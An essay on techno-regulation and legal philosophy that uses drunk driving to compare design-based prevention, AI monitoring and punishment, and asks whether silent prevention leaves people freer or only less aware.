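# Preventing harm by design instead of by watching: techno-regulation and the feeling of being controlled

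## Four ways to stop a harmful act

Techno-regulation, which legal scholars also call technological management, means designing products, places or processes so that people cannot carry out unwanted acts. A criminal statute forbids an act and threatens to punish anyone who commits it, but people willing to take that risk can still commit it. Techno-regulation prevents the act beforehand, so there is no violator to catch.

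The practice is old. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, includes pyramids, fences, safes and vehicle immobilisers as examples. The theory dates largely from the 1990s, when many people believed that governments could not control the internet. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig (1998) replied in *The Laws of Cyberspace* that the internet's software already set the terms on which people used it, and that governments could push for software that allowed more control. The British legal theorist Roger Brownsword later extended the idea to biotechnology and the design of everyday places, and asked what a society loses when it replaces rules with design. He worries that people who cannot do wrong have also lost the chance to do right by choice. The deaths and injuries that a good design might prevent weigh against this concern.

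### One offence, four arrangements

Drunk driving is a good running example because a government can try to prevent it in very different ways. A town could admit only self-driving cars with no steering wheel or pedals, so that nobody could drive, drunk or sober. This is a *plain barrier*, which removes an option for everyone without detecting who is acting or why. A sober nurse on her way to a night shift would be as unable to drive as a drunk man leaving the pub. A law that merely forbade driving would be different, because people would still be able to drive and the town would depend on the police to stop them.

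The town could instead allow only cars that measure the driver's alcohol level and won't start if it is over the limit. This is a *conditional block*, which checks the situation and blocks only the acts it classifies as harmful. Sober drivers can still drive, which the plain barrier would prevent. But the car has to test every driver on every trip, and its sensor will sometimes be wrong.

Under *watch and stop*, every car starts. An AI system monitors traffic through cameras on the road and in the cabin, and stops a car when it classifies the driver as drunk. Until then, a drunk driver on the road is a danger.

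Traffic cameras are a familiar example of *detect and punish*. Nothing interferes with the journey, but a camera records the car, the police identify the driver, and some weeks later a court imposes a fine or takes away the licence.

### Lessig's four constraints

In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) pictures a person as a dot under pressure from four sides: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Under the law, a drunk driver risks conviction. Social norms discourage drunk driving because a host would think less of a guest who reached for his keys. The market works through prices, for instance when a tax makes drink more expensive or an insurer charges more after an offence. Architecture is the physical and technical world as people find it, including a car that will not start for a drunk driver. Each constraint burdens a person in a different way, and the regulation that a person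 faces is the sum of all four.

Governments can use law to change the other three. In Lessig's example, a government that wants people to wear seatbelts could require them by statute, fund campaigns to stigmatise going without, subsidise insurers who give belt-wearers a discount, or make carmakers install automatic belts or an ignition lock.

The choice among these tools depends partly on cost, and sometimes design is clearly better. A life sentence might end the theft of car radios, but so might a radio that works only in the car it came with, which is probably cheaper and avoids a barbaric penalty. Lessig does not think that efficiency settles the matter, however. A life sentence for illegal parking would be unjust even though it would clear the streets and put hardly anyone in prison.

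In the book's appendix, Lessig explains two features that set architecture apart from the other constraints. The first is that nobody has to enforce it. "Laws need police, prosecutors, and courts to have an effect; a lock does not," he writes. Even disapproval requires someone to notice and react, whereas a lock works until somebody removes it.

Lessig uses nuclear missiles to illustrate what self-execution changes. Originally, crews in the silos had to carry out an order to launch, and in tests the army found them unreliable. Wiring every missile to a single button on the President's desk would solve that problem, but it would also remove the soldiers' chance to refuse. He adds that self-execution matters most for unjust rules, because a regime that builds its rules into machines no longer depends on anyone's loyalty. In a milder, everyday case, a police officer who stops a slightly drunk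 father driving an injured child to hospital can let him continue, whereas an ignition lock would keep his car from starting unless its designers had allowed for such emergencies.

The other feature is that architecture works on people who do not know about it. A lock keeps a thief out even if he does not realise the door is locked. An alcohol sensor that stops a car from starting keeps a drunk man off the road even if he has never heard of such sensors and thinks the car is broken. Law cannot work this way, because secretly punishing people for offences they had never heard of would deter no one.

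Neither feature makes architecture all-powerful. People pick locks and break down doors, and Lessig says plainly that a structure influences behaviour without determining it.

Lessig applies this analysis to computers with his best-known slogan, "code is law". By code he means the software and hardware that make up the online world. A website's programmer can choose to require a password, which keeps strangers out as a locked door does. Lessig acknowledges lawyers' objection that code is no more law than the design of an aeroplane is, and that citizens have no claim to debate the design of private products. He answers that code and law both steer people by limiting their options and discouraging deviation. Whether public values should apply to code is therefore open to debate, even if code is not law by definition.

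Brownsword (2019) remarks in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* that nobody has to accept that code *is* law. For most purposes, it is enough to treat both as parts of one regulatory environment.

### Raising the cost of an act and removing it

Lessig therefore treats a locked door as one deterrent among several. Brownsword and the American law professor Michael Rich think something different happens once the act becomes impossible.

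Lucy quotes Brownsword's definition of technological management from a 2015 article. Under this definition, regulators design products or places, or automate processes, either to make impossible actions that rules alone would otherwise govern or to exclude the people who would otherwise take part. The alcohol sensor prevents drunk driving but leaves the driver in place, while the car without a steering wheel removes the driver altogether.

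In the 2019 article, Brownsword describes a regulator that thinks people ought not to do some act and builds that view into a design instead of a rule. The people affected then encounter only what they can and cannot do, rather than a message about what they ought to do. Brownsword says that such measures limit people's "practical (not the paper) options". For example, a statute against drunk driving may remain unchanged even though cars that prevent drunk driving have left it with nothing to do.

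Much technology in law enforcement stops short of this. In *The regulatory environment*, a chapter of his 2019 book, Brownsword mentions a car whose sensors caution a driver affected by drink. The driver can ignore the caution, so the device only supports the rule. For speeding, he borrows a scale from the criminologist Pat O'Malley. The softest device warns the driver, a harder one reports the excess speed to a central registry, and the hardest disables the vehicle or works its brakes by remote control, which turns detection into prevention. The scale also shows how similar the arrangements in the drunk-driving example can be. An alcohol sensor that keeps measuring during the drive and can stop the engine is hard to tell from an AI that watches and halts.

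Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, identifies three points at which technology can intervene. Before the act, it can make wrongdoing impossible. During the act, it can detect the offence and help identify and apprehend the offender, so that people can do wrong but cannot get away with it. After the act, at the correction stage, it can make the offender unable to repeat it.

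Plain barriers and conditional blocks both intervene before the act. A court that orders a convicted drunk driver to have an alcohol lock in his car intervenes after the act, even though the device may be identical to the one the town in the example puts in every car. The middle point should be split in two, because Brownsword has in mind detection that leads to arrest and punishment, whereas an AI that pulls the car over to the kerb can end the offence without punishing anybody.

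Rich's concept is narrower than Brownsword's. Rich, in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), uses the term *impossibility structure* for government action that aims to make it effectively impossible for individuals to engage in forbidden conduct. He wrote with a real device in view, an alcohol detection system that the American government and carmakers were then developing. His definition has three parts, and each leaves something out:

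- The government must be behind the measure. Householders who put bars on their own windows are protecting themselves, and some of their neighbours will not bother. A mandate reaches far more houses, and it also raises constitutional questions that private precautions do not.
- The measure must prevent the act and not merely make it unwise. A camera that catches everyone who runs a red light is a very effective deterrent. A device that senses the red light and applies the brakes is an impossibility structure.
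- The measure must apply to everyone, without any prior finding about the individual. An alcohol lock for convicted drunk drivers fails this test, because a court has already found a reason to restrict those people. When the same lock goes into every new car, the justification has to come from somewhere else.

Both the car without a wheel and the car with a sensor meet these criteria, provided the state requires them. If a carmaker installed the sensor voluntarily, that would be technological management in Brownsword's sense, but Rich's term would not cover it.

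Rich distinguishes traditional crime-fighting, which tells people that they "shouldn't" do something, from an impossibility structure, which ensures that they "can't". He is arguing against Danny Rosenthal, a legal commentator who regards digital prevention as a more effective version of obstacles that governments already use, such as the steering lock that makes a car harder to steal. On Rich's account, those obstacles still work through a person's reasoning, because the person weighs the extra trouble and may give up. An impossibility structure makes the attempt fail without trying to influence that reasoning.

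The sensor makes drunk driving only "effectively" impossible. A determined drunk might borrow an old car without one or persuade a sober friend to start the engine, and for him the block just makes the offence harder, as Rosenthal would say. But it stops most drivers on most nights. Rich's contrast is most accurate as a description of what the two kinds of measure aim at, and he accordingly judges an impossibility structure by how much of the conduct it prevents.

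### Being free and feeling free

People who argue about these arrangements often confuse the questions of whether the harmful act is possible, whether anyone is watching, and whether the person knows about the arrangement. The drunk-driving example shows that the answers vary independently.

| Arrangement | Can a drunk person set off? | Does anything observe the driver? | Must the driver know of it for it to work? |
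|---|---|---|---|
| Plain barrier | No, and neither can a sober one | No | No |
| Conditional block | No | A sensor takes a measurement on each trip | No |
| Watch and stop | Yes, until the system halts the car | Yes, throughout the journey | No |
| Detect and punish | Yes | Yes, enough to identify offenders | Yes, if it is to deter |

Blocking and watching can be used together or separately. A brick wall across a road blocks traffic without any monitoring. In a 1998 lecture, Lessig compared two university networks. At Chicago, anybody could plug in a machine and use the internet anonymously. Harvard blocked unregistered machines from connecting and could trace what registered ones did.

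The methods also differ in whether people need to know about them. Detect and punish has to be publicized, for the reason Lessig gives about secret laws, but a block does not. Brownsword notes that designers can solve a problem of which the people regulated "might not even be aware". *Silent prevention* is prevention that nobody discloses to the person prevented. The town may never announce that its cars contain alcohol sensors, or it may announce the sensors but program the car to give no reason when it refuses to start, so that the driver blames the battery. Someone who never tries to drive drunk could drive for decades with an unannounced sensor and never be stopped by it.

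On the simplest reading, whether a person is free depends on which acts other people leave open to him, but whether he feels free depends on what he notices and believes about that. Lessig draws a related contrast between a constraint as an observer sees it and as the person under it experiences it. An observer sees that a lock acts before a burglary and a prison sentence after it. A law-abiding neighbour may experience the two alike, because he recoils at the mere thought of breaking in. Lessig is writing about the timing of constraints and does not offer a theory of freedom, but his contrast applies here. A driver can feel watched because of an empty camera housing by the road, or feel unconstrained even though a silent sensor has removed an option.

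Designers can influence the feeling directly. Lessig tells of an airline whose Monday-morning passengers complained about the wait for their bags. The airline began parking those flights at gates farther from the baggage hall, so the bags were there when the passengers arrived. The complaints stopped, though Lessig gives no indication that passengers got their bags any sooner.

A comparison between prevention and watching can go wrong in the same way. Most people would not drive drunk under any of the four arrangements. Under watch and stop they would be on camera for every journey, while under a silent conditional block they would notice nothing, so they would probably report feeling freer with the block. That report would be evidence of what they were aware of, but not of how many acts they could still perform or who had the power to block more.

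Comparing a secret block with a visible watcher is also unfair, because a watcher can hide and a town can announce a block. Of the three separate questions, the central one is whether an AI that silently makes harmful acts impossible leaves people freer than an AI that watches them and steps in, or only less aware of what they cannot do.

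## The case for removing the option

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defended blocking harmful acts some two centuries before anyone called it techno-regulation. As a utilitarian, he judged laws by the happiness and suffering they cause. In *Principles of the Penal Code*, first published in French in 1802, he observes that people who want to stop a harmful act think first of forbidding it and punishing whoever does it, which he calls direct legislation. He calls measures that keep offences from happening in the first place *indirect legislation*, and he thought nobody had yet studied it properly. He left his own work on it incomplete. According to the *Editors’ introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, he never published the essay in which he explained most fully why people choose badly and what governments can do about it.

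Bentham argues that even the best possible system of punishment comes too late, because a court can act only once somebody has committed the offence. Punishment is also an evil in itself, because it frightens people, puts defendants through a prosecution before anyone knows whether they are guilty, and makes innocent people suffer along with the offender. And many harmful acts escape it, because they are too common, too easy to hide or too hard to define, or because public opinion is on the offender's side. Drunk driving can escape punishment for several of these reasons. A driver who gets home without hitting anything leaves no victim to complain, and his friends may not think he did anything very wrong.

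Bentham argues that a person needs the inclination, the knowledge and the power to commit an offence, and that a government can try to prevent offences by acting on any of the three. He condemns attempts to keep people ignorant, which he blames for censorship and the Inquisition. He finds the most methods under inclination, but he is most confident about power, writing that "success is certain" where a government can take away the power to do harm.

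People use the same powers for good and bad ends. Bentham points out that a man without hands cannot steal, but he cannot work either. He therefore advises lawmakers to control the objects offenders need rather than their bodies, except for imprisonment in some cases. He compares the lawmaker to a nurse who puts bars on the windows and a grate around the fire, and he counts bans on counterfeiters' tools, poisons and easily hidden weapons as similar precautions. His favorite example is the English habit of cutting a banknote in two and posting the halves separately, so that a thief who stole one half could not spend it.

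The banknote trick and the ban on tools work differently, though Bentham treats them together. Cutting a note in half protects it without the police. The police still have to enforce a ban on counterfeiters' tools, but against a few toolmakers instead of many counterfeiters. Similarly, a town that requires alcohol sensors no longer needs to catch drunk drivers, but it must still make sure that carmakers fit the sensors and that owners leave them in.

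Bentham acknowledged that indirect legislation allows secrecy. He wrote that a lawmaker who punishes declares war on offenders, while one who prevents "does not announce his whole design". British law at the time limited how much gunpowder people could keep at home, officially because of the danger of explosions. Bentham declined to say whether the government also had a political motive, but he observed that such rules can deprive people of the means to revolt.

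### From opportunity to structure

Criminologists and lawyers took up the idea again in the late twentieth century. In *"Situational" Crime Prevention* (1980), the British criminologist Ronald Clarke argued that his field put too much effort into what disposes some people to crime and too little into the situations in which people commit it. Rich summarises the approach as governments changing those situations to make a crime less possible or less worthwhile. West Germany, for example, made steering-column locks compulsory on all new vehicles to prevent theft. Making the locks compulsory left thieves with fewer unprotected cars to try, which partly answers the worry that a thief who gives up on one car will steal another.

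The American law professor Neal Katyal applied similar thinking to buildings in *Architecture as Crime Control* (2002). He recommends protecting likely targets and designing spaces so that residents and passers-by can see what is happening, residents' areas are clearly marked, and neighbours get to know one another. Much of this works by having more people watch, so designing against crime is not always an alternative to surveillance. Rich complains that Katyal presumes eliminating crime is an overriding goal, and so avoids the hard question of when preventing it means giving up too much.

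In *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006), Edward Cheng, another American law professor, argues that legislatures rely too heavily on prohibitions. He calls a prohibition backed by a penalty "fiat" and the alternative "structure", meaning a mechanism or procedure that makes unwanted behaviour less profitable or more troublesome. Structure is a wider category than Rich's impossibility structures because it includes obstacles that leave the act possible.

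Cheng is mainly concerned with offences that ordinary people commit without much shame, such as speeding. A government can try to deter them by catching more offenders or by punishing them more severely. Catching more would take police away from violent crime, and enough surveillance to make a difference would feel like a police state. Harsher penalties do not help much either. People tend not to notice small increases, while large ones for minor offences seem so unfair that police and prosecutors may hesitate to apply them. Cheng cites research suggesting that a 50 per cent chance of punishment deters people somewhat and a 10 per cent chance hardly at all, but the figures derive from laboratory work on conditioning and may not hold for drivers.

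Cheng's example of successful structure is the American income tax. Employers withhold tax from wages, and the tax authority receives reports of interest and dividends. Compliance is far higher on these kinds of income than on income that neither withholding nor reporting covers. But reporting is a form of watching, because the authority learns what people have earned. Cheng thinks structure can reduce offending to a small number of determined people, whom the criminal law must still punish.

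### What people would gain

Rich sets out in detail what society gains when a crime becomes impossible. All of it depends on the block working as intended.

The most obvious benefit of making an offence impossible is that it has no victim. In *Lex Machina*, Gavaghan (2017) gives the simplest utilitarian argument, which is that if a government lets a harm happen and then punishes the person responsible, at least two people suffer, and prevention could have spared them both. Rich adds that the harm is substantial almost by definition, because a legislature has judged the act bad enough to be a crime. That is true of drunk driving but not of every offence. Cheng mentions a statute that punished teachers for failing to carry first-aid kits on field trips. A school bus that would not start without a kit would make that crime impossible but prevent very little harm.

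The would-be offender benefits too. Rich cites a 2008 estimate that keeping one person in prison costs the public a little under $24,000 a year, but the prisoner loses far more. Imprisonment damages his chances of work, strains his family and can leave his children with emotional problems. Neighbourhoods also suffer when many of their adults are in prison. A drunk man whose car won't start has to find another way home, but the next morning he still has his licence and his job, and he has not killed anyone. Defenders of the block can therefore say that it serves his interest as well as that of everyone else on the road.

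Prevention also leaves officials with fewer chances to abuse their power. Under ordinary law enforcement, the police choose whom to investigate, prosecutors choose whom to charge and judges choose how severely to punish. Rich points out that race, sex, politics or personal dislike can influence all these choices. The police also stop innocent people, and they would have no reason to stop anyone for a crime that could not happen. Cheng thinks arbitrary enforcement is a particular danger when ordinary people routinely break a law, because an officer who could stop almost any driver can pick the ones he dislikes.

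A sensor with one limit for every driver takes these decisions away from the police, but its designers still have to set the limit and decide how many false readings to tolerate. Because they make these choices once, for everyone, they have less opportunity than a police officer to favour a friend or punish an enemy, but any mistake they make goes into every car.

Removing the option also treats people more equally. A fine that would ruin a cleaner may be a minor nuisance to a banker, whereas the sensor stops both of them from driving. The block can still be harder on the cleaner, who may have no other way to get home, while the banker can call a chauffeur. Rich acknowledges that some crimes are open only to certain groups, so a structure that prevents those crimes will affect those groups more.

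Rich also raises the possibility of a "virtuous spiral". If an offence becomes very rare, people may come to see it as something one simply does not do, and may put pressure on the few who still try. The block would then become less necessary. This is the least certain of the benefits because it depends on people changing their attitudes, which the block itself does not require.

An AI that watches traffic and stops drunk drivers could provide many of the same benefits as a block. If it acted early enough, there would be no victim. The town could choose not to prosecute, and the system could apply the same standard to every driver. Defenders of the block need another argument to show that it is better than watching, and the most interesting one is about freedom.

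### Dependence on things

The argument goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762), which describes how a tutor should bring up an imaginary boy. Rousseau argues that dependence on things is part of nature and does no harm to freedom, whereas dependence on people corrupts both the master and the person who depends on him. He therefore advises the tutor to restrain the boy's unreasonable wishes with physical obstacles rather than orders.

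Rousseau hoped that a state could do something similar for adults. If its laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, and no human force could overcome them, dependence on people would turn back into dependence on things. No eighteenth-century government could make such laws, but a car that will not start for a drunk driver comes much closer to one.

Applied to the choice between blocking and watching, the argument has three premises:

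1. Being limited by things does not reduce people's freedom in the way that being subject to other people does.
2. A block built into a product or place is a thing.
3. Someone who lives under a watcher with the power to intervene is subject to other people, even if the watcher is a machine that acts for them.

If all three are true, the block leaves people freer than the watcher does. Rousseau also claims that people patiently accept necessity but resent the ill will of others. His example is a child who asks for more of something and hears that there is none left. The child will not rebel, Rousseau says, unless he thinks the answer is a lie.

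The first premise is worth taking seriously because a driver who depends on a police officer's judgement has reason to flatter him and worry about his mood, whereas a traveller blocked by a river has no such reason. An officer who has the discretion to wave through a father with an injured child can also wave through his own friends. People under that kind of power may start to behave with the officer in mind even when he leaves them alone.

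The claim about feeling is weaker than it looks, because people's reactions to an obstacle depend on what they believe caused it. In the 1970s, a physical device kept American cars from starting until the driver fastened a seatbelt. The public, knowing that the government had ordered it, complained about "Big Brotherism". Gavaghan describes a similar reaction in 2014, when the owners of a London apartment block caused an uproar by putting metal studs outside it to keep homeless people from sleeping there. He asks whether anyone with a warm bed to go home to would even have noticed if the owners had planted a flowerbed instead. A flowerbed would also have kept people from sleeping there, but it would have looked like decoration.

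### The tutor behind the things

Rousseau's own tutor is the biggest problem for the second premise. The boy believes that he is dealing with nature, but the tutor has secretly arranged much of what happens to him. Rousseau also describes dealing with a spoiled boy who insisted on going for walks whenever he pleased. He let the boy go out alone, but first arranged for neighbours to make discouraging remarks and for a friend to follow him unseen. The boy thought he was on his own, but he was being both controlled and watched.

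Rousseau admits how much power this gives the tutor. He says that the pupil should always believe he is the master while the tutor really is, and that subjection is most complete when it keeps the appearance of freedom, because it then captures the will itself. He offers this as advice to teachers, not as a warning. He can defend it by saying that the pupil is a child and that the tutor is preparing him for independence. A government that secretly arranges adults' surroundings cannot use this defense, because it is not preparing them for a time when the arrangement will end.

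A designed obstacle is a physical thing, but Rousseau prefers things because they have no will behind them. Somebody chose to put an alcohol sensor in the car to stop drunk people from driving, and may later decide to change it. The more the obstacle continues to depend on such decisions, the less Rousseau's argument applies to it. Once a wall is up, it stands in everyone's way, and its builder would have to go to some trouble to alter it. A sensor with a permanent limit is fairly similar. But if the manufacturer can adjust the sensor remotely, the driver depends on the manufacturer every time he gets into the car.

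Gavaghan gives an example of how suddenly people can discover this kind of dependence. In July 2009, during a dispute over publishing rights, Amazon deleted several e-books from the Kindles of customers who had bought them. Until then, the customers could have thought of those books as their own, like the paper books on their shelves. Amazon apologised, but the customers now knew that they kept their books only as long as the company allowed it. An AI that decides each case afresh, under rules its operator can rewrite overnight, is even less like a wall or a river, and for the person it blocks, it has much in common with an official.

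Secrecy makes the problem worse. A drunk driver who thinks his battery is flat may accept this as patiently as the child who is told that there is nothing left. But Rousseau said that the child's patience depends on believing the answer, and the driver is calm only because he believes something false.

### Hayek's conditions

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that a law, though made by people, can affect a person's plans as a natural obstacle would. He defines coercion as controlling someone's circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, they must serve the other person's purposes instead of following a plan of their own. A law need not coerce people in this way if they know in advance what will happen when they do a certain thing and can avoid doing it, because they can then plan around the law as they plan around a river. Eliezer Yudkowsky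 later applied the idea of stable, predictable rules to a world governed by a superintelligence.

Hayek's comparison applies only to rules that are general, known in advance and aimed at no particular person. An alcohol sensor that stops a car from starting can meet these conditions if it is announced and its limit is published. A woman who plans to drink at a wedding knows that her car will not start afterwards, so she books a taxi. The sensor would fail the conditions if it had a stricter setting for people the police dislike, or if its limit changed without notice.

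Even these conditions do not guarantee much freedom. Hayek concedes that a general rule can be severely restrictive, but he thinks this unlikely as long as the people who make and enforce the rules also have to live under them. That safeguard fails when a rule doesn't stop its makers from doing anything they want to do. Armrests on a bench prevent everyone from lying down, but their purpose is to keep homeless people away, and a government minister has no need to sleep there.

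Hayek's account is hardest to reconcile with silent prevention, because people cannot plan around a rule they do not know exists. Nature does not announce its obstacles either, but a traveller can learn when a river floods. A driver who blames his battery learns nothing about the sensor and may buy a new battery. Hayek also treats deception much like coercion, because a deceiver gets another person to do what he wants by manipulating the information that person relies on.

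If a town announced its sensors but the car did not show why it wouldn't start, the town would meet Hayek's conditions only in part. Drivers could plan their evenings around the rule, but they would not know whether they had reached the limit or the car had broken down. They would also find it hard to challenge a false reading.

Bentham's lawmaker cannot use Hayek's defence because he keeps part of his design secret. Enforcement by watching can sometimes be defended this way. For example, an AI that stops every driver who exceeds a published limit satisfies Hayek's conditions better than a secret sensor that prevents the same drivers from setting off.

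## The case for leaving people able to do wrong

Hayek wanted governments to announce their rules so that people could plan around them. In the late 1950s, the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defended ordinary criminal law on similar grounds and called it a "choosing system". He asked why courts excuse people who broke the law by accident, under threat or while insane. Bentham had answered that the threat of punishment cannot deter such people, so punishing them does no good. Hart replied that punishing them might do some good, by deterring sane people who hoped to get off by faking an excuse. If deterrence were all that mattered, a state might do better to allow no excuses.

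In Hart's view, excuses protect people's control over their own lives. Anyone can find out what the law forbids and what the punishment is, then decide whether the forbidden act is worth the punishment. People who decide to obey can be fairly sure that the state will leave them alone, even if they later cause harm by accident. Nayfeld explains in *Criminal responsibility* that Hart would punish only lawbreakers who had certain capacities and a fair opportunity to obey, and that he defended this rule by appealing to liberty and justice, not utility.

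An alcohol sensor takes away the choice that Hart describes, but he may not have minded, because he was defending excuses for people who face punishment and the sensor punishes no one. His view of law is still relevant, though. He saw law as giving people reasons and then leaving the decision to them. Lucy has a similar view. He says he could order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves every 14 October, but the order would be silly, because trees can neither understand a rule nor adjust to it. Lawmakers have to assume that people can do both, while the designer of an alcohol sensor does not.

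### East coast and West coast

Brownsword asks whether losing this choice would still matter if techno-regulation were ideal in every other way. His 2006 article opens with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state uses aversion therapy to make Alex, a violent teenager, incapable of violence. The prison chaplain protests that Alex can no longer make moral choices, and even thinks choosing wrong is better than behaving well through conditioning. The doctor in charge replies that he cares only about cutting crime.

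Brownsword sides with the chaplain but thinks the chaplain goes too far. People, including Alex's victims, have to be alive to lead moral lives. He therefore defends the weaker claim that it is better to choose to do right, for the right reason, than to do right because of conditioning. But people who can choose to do right can also choose to do wrong, and others will get hurt.

To test the idea, Brownsword imagines two communities. The East coast resembles a modern democracy, where regulators use laws, social pressure and prices, and some people disobey anyway. On the West coast, regulators rely entirely on technology, designing products, places and perhaps people so that only approved conduct is possible. Brownsword makes the West coast as attractive as he can by assuming that its regulators always follow their best understanding of morality. He suspects he may not fully believe this, but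 even when he tries his best to, he feels reluctant to move there.

Brownsword explains the reluctance by dividing moral choice into three layers. People choose whether to try to live morally. They help decide what the community's standards should be. And when tempted, they choose whether to keep to those standards. An East coast driver can take other people's safety seriously, argue at a public meeting about the alcohol limit, and leave her keys at home when she goes to a party. West coast residents have no chance to make these choices. Brownsword calls a society that protects all three layers a *moral community*, and says its members express their dignity as human beings by doing the right thing for the right reason.

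### Catching every offender

Brownsword then looks for a compromise that would make the East coast safer without turning it into the West coast. His first proposal lets regulators use technology only to detect offences, identify offenders and bring them to court. They may not use it to make a crime impossible beforehand or to disable an offender afterwards. Alex stays free to attack people, but if the technology works, he will be caught and punished every time.

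The chaplain might welcome this, since it leaves every wrong act possible. But Brownsword objects that near-certain detection undermines the choice it leaves open. If drivers know that cameras will catch everyone who drives drunk, most will avoid doing it out of fear and will hardly need to think about the people they might kill.

Brownsword illustrates the point with the Ring of Gyges from Plato's *Republic*, which makes its wearer invisible. A shepherd uses the ring to seduce a queen and kill a king, and the character who tells the story thinks that anyone else with such a ring would behave just as badly. Brownsword draws the more hopeful lesson that people have the most room to act for moral reasons when nobody can be caught. When punishment is certain, they act out of fear and do the right thing "but not for the right reason".

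Brownsword considers the reply that East coast people already obey largely out of fear, so better detection only strengthens an existing threat. He answers that a small risk of punishment leaves room for conscience, but an overwhelming one makes it almost impossible for a community to become more moral over time. He returned to the subject in a lecture that discussed security cameras, DNA profiling and biometrics. According to SCL's *Regulating Technologies* (2009), he warned that as technology squeezes free will out of people's decisions, their motives become prudential instead of moral, even if the technology enforces the right values.

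Brownsword gives no evidence for this argument about how people think. Fear and conscience may not compete as directly as he suggests. A driver can worry about losing her licence and also be horrified at the thought of killing a child.

If he is right, though, people who value moral choice can't rely on watching to preserve it. Under watch and stop, a drunk man can still start his car and set off, which a block would prevent. But if he knows that an AI will pull him over at the end of the street, setting off is pointless, and it is also risky if the police will then prosecute him. He therefore has little more reason to consult his conscience than a man whose car won't start.

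Brownsword also raises two objections on behalf of victims. First, the proposal gives Alex the same option to "obey or pay" whether he is planning minor mischief or murder, and no punishment can bring a murdered person back to life. Brownsword imagines that reformers finally persuade Alex to live decently, only for another young thug to choose him as his first victim. Second, the proposal ignores an offender's record, so somebody who has committed the same crime many times gets another chance to commit it. East coast regulators want people to obey the law and do not regard punishment as a tax on breaking it. At some point it becomes clear that a particular offender will not obey.

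### Removing only the gravest harms

Brownsword's second proposal puts safety first by letting regulators make an act impossible if it seriously threatens people's basic interests and the community considers it indisputably wrong. The block may even be permanent and biological. Lesser offences remain possible, monitoring must not be unduly intrusive, and offenders receive treatment like Alex's only if they give informed consent. Alex could still be a nuisance, but he could not seriously hurt anyone. Drunk driving would be a strong candidate for a block, because it kills people and hardly anyone defends it.

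Critics could object that the line between grave and minor offences is blurred, or that offenders' consent will often not be genuine. Brownsword thinks a deeper objection is that the proposal removes moral choice where it matters most. People's strongest reason for restraint is that others need safety from violence to live their lives. If nobody can be violent, people can make moral choices only about minor matters.

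He finds it hard to explain why this loss should outweigh the lives the block would save. One explanation is that mutual respect gives everyone the security to pursue their own plans. But this makes morality a means to security, which the West coast might provide more of. Another explanation is that choosing well is part of being human, which will sound mystical to anyone who does not already believe it.

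Brownsword's preferred explanation comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that people who act on their own purposes would be irrational to deny that they must respect others who do the same. If Gewirth is right, people who do right for the right reason preserve their integrity as rational beings, whether or not this makes anyone safer. Brownsword admits that the argument is complex and contested.

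He also gives a more practical reason for caution. He separates doing what morality requires from trying in good faith to do it. Regulators could perhaps safely build morality's requirements into people's surroundings if they knew exactly what those were. Nobody does, so a block may prevent someone from doing what he sincerely, and perhaps correctly, believes to be his duty. An ignition lock would stop the father in Lessig's example from driving an injured child to hospital.

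This argument is easier to accept than the chaplain's because it depends only on designers sometimes making mistakes, not on temptation being good for people. It also gives designers a reason to include an *override*, which lets a blocked person go ahead anyway, usually on the condition that the action is recorded or explained.

Brownsword briefly considers reversing the proposal, so that regulators would use technology against antisocial behaviour and leave serious crime possible as a setting for moral development. He concedes that East coast people are unlikely to find this sensible.

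### A shield instead of a block

Perhaps regulators could protect the victim without disabling the offender. Brownsword imagines a lightweight flak jacket that nobody can take off. An attacker who strikes someone wearing one feels as if he has hit a brick wall. He can still choose to attack, but he can injure only himself.

Brownsword thinks this probably fails too, although it seems to give both sides what they want. If Alex cannot do any real harm, his attack is hardly wrongdoing, and he proves nothing by holding back. On this view, people learn to do right only if they can also do real wrong.

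The objection is much stronger if Alex knows about the jacket. If he doesn't, he still believes he is deciding whether to injure somebody, and he has the same moral reasons to stop as he would if the danger were real. He loses only the experience of having hurt someone. That experience may teach some people remorse, but it would be terrible to let people be hurt for the sake of that lesson.

Finding no compromise, Brownsword compares the two coasts again, this time supposing that the East coast is as safe as the West, that nearly everybody there does right for the right reason, and that the courts can deal with the occasional offender like Alex. He then prefers the East coast, because its people understand what it is to do wrong and take part in debating the rules. West coast regulators could close the gap by telling people about the blocks, although people might then rebel or demand a say.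 If regulators gave them a real say, it would no longer be the West coast. Regulators could also let people face moral tests in a virtual environment, but Brownsword doubts that these could match real ones.

The comparison assumes that the East coast is safe, as real societies are not. Brownsword recognises this and asks whether it is sensible "to prefer morality to mortality", but admits that he has not reached a decisive conclusion. People who value moral community only as a way to stay safe should abandon it for any technology that works better, while those who value it for its own sake may be defending a familiar way of life merely because they like it. Gewirth's argument avoids this dilemma, but only for people who accept it. The philosopher John Harris has also defended the freedom to do wrong, and critics have answered him with the God Machine, an imaginary computer that stops people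 from deciding to commit grave wrongs.

Scientists might also discover that nobody ever makes a real choice, though Brownsword does not claim to know whether they will. He points out that such a discovery would not help the case for West coast regulation, because its regulators also believe that they freely choose to do the right thing when they design everyone else's conduct.

### Where Brownsword later drew the line

 

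In a 2019 article, Brownsword sorts regulators' responsibilities into three tiers. The highest is to protect the conditions that any human society needs. People must be able to stay alive, to form and pursue their own plans, and to develop and practise moral agency. The second is to protect the values that define a particular community, and the third is to balance competing interests day to day. A higher responsibility always outranks a lower one, so a government could not justify a design that destroyed moral agency on the grounds that it was cheap and convenient.

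Brownsword illustrates the loss of moral agency with an imaginary version of ancient Athens, borrowed from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Its laws work so smoothly that people hardly notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why their actions are good or what a good life would be. Brownsword concludes that their good behavior depends too much on the laws for them to count as moral beings.

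The ranking does not settle the argument about drunk driving, because both sides can appeal to the highest tier. The sensor protects lives, while its critics want to protect moral agency. Brownsword recognises that a measure can protect life and still damage agency. He allows a community to compromise one of these basic conditions to protect a more important one, and supporters of the sensor would say that staying alive is more important.

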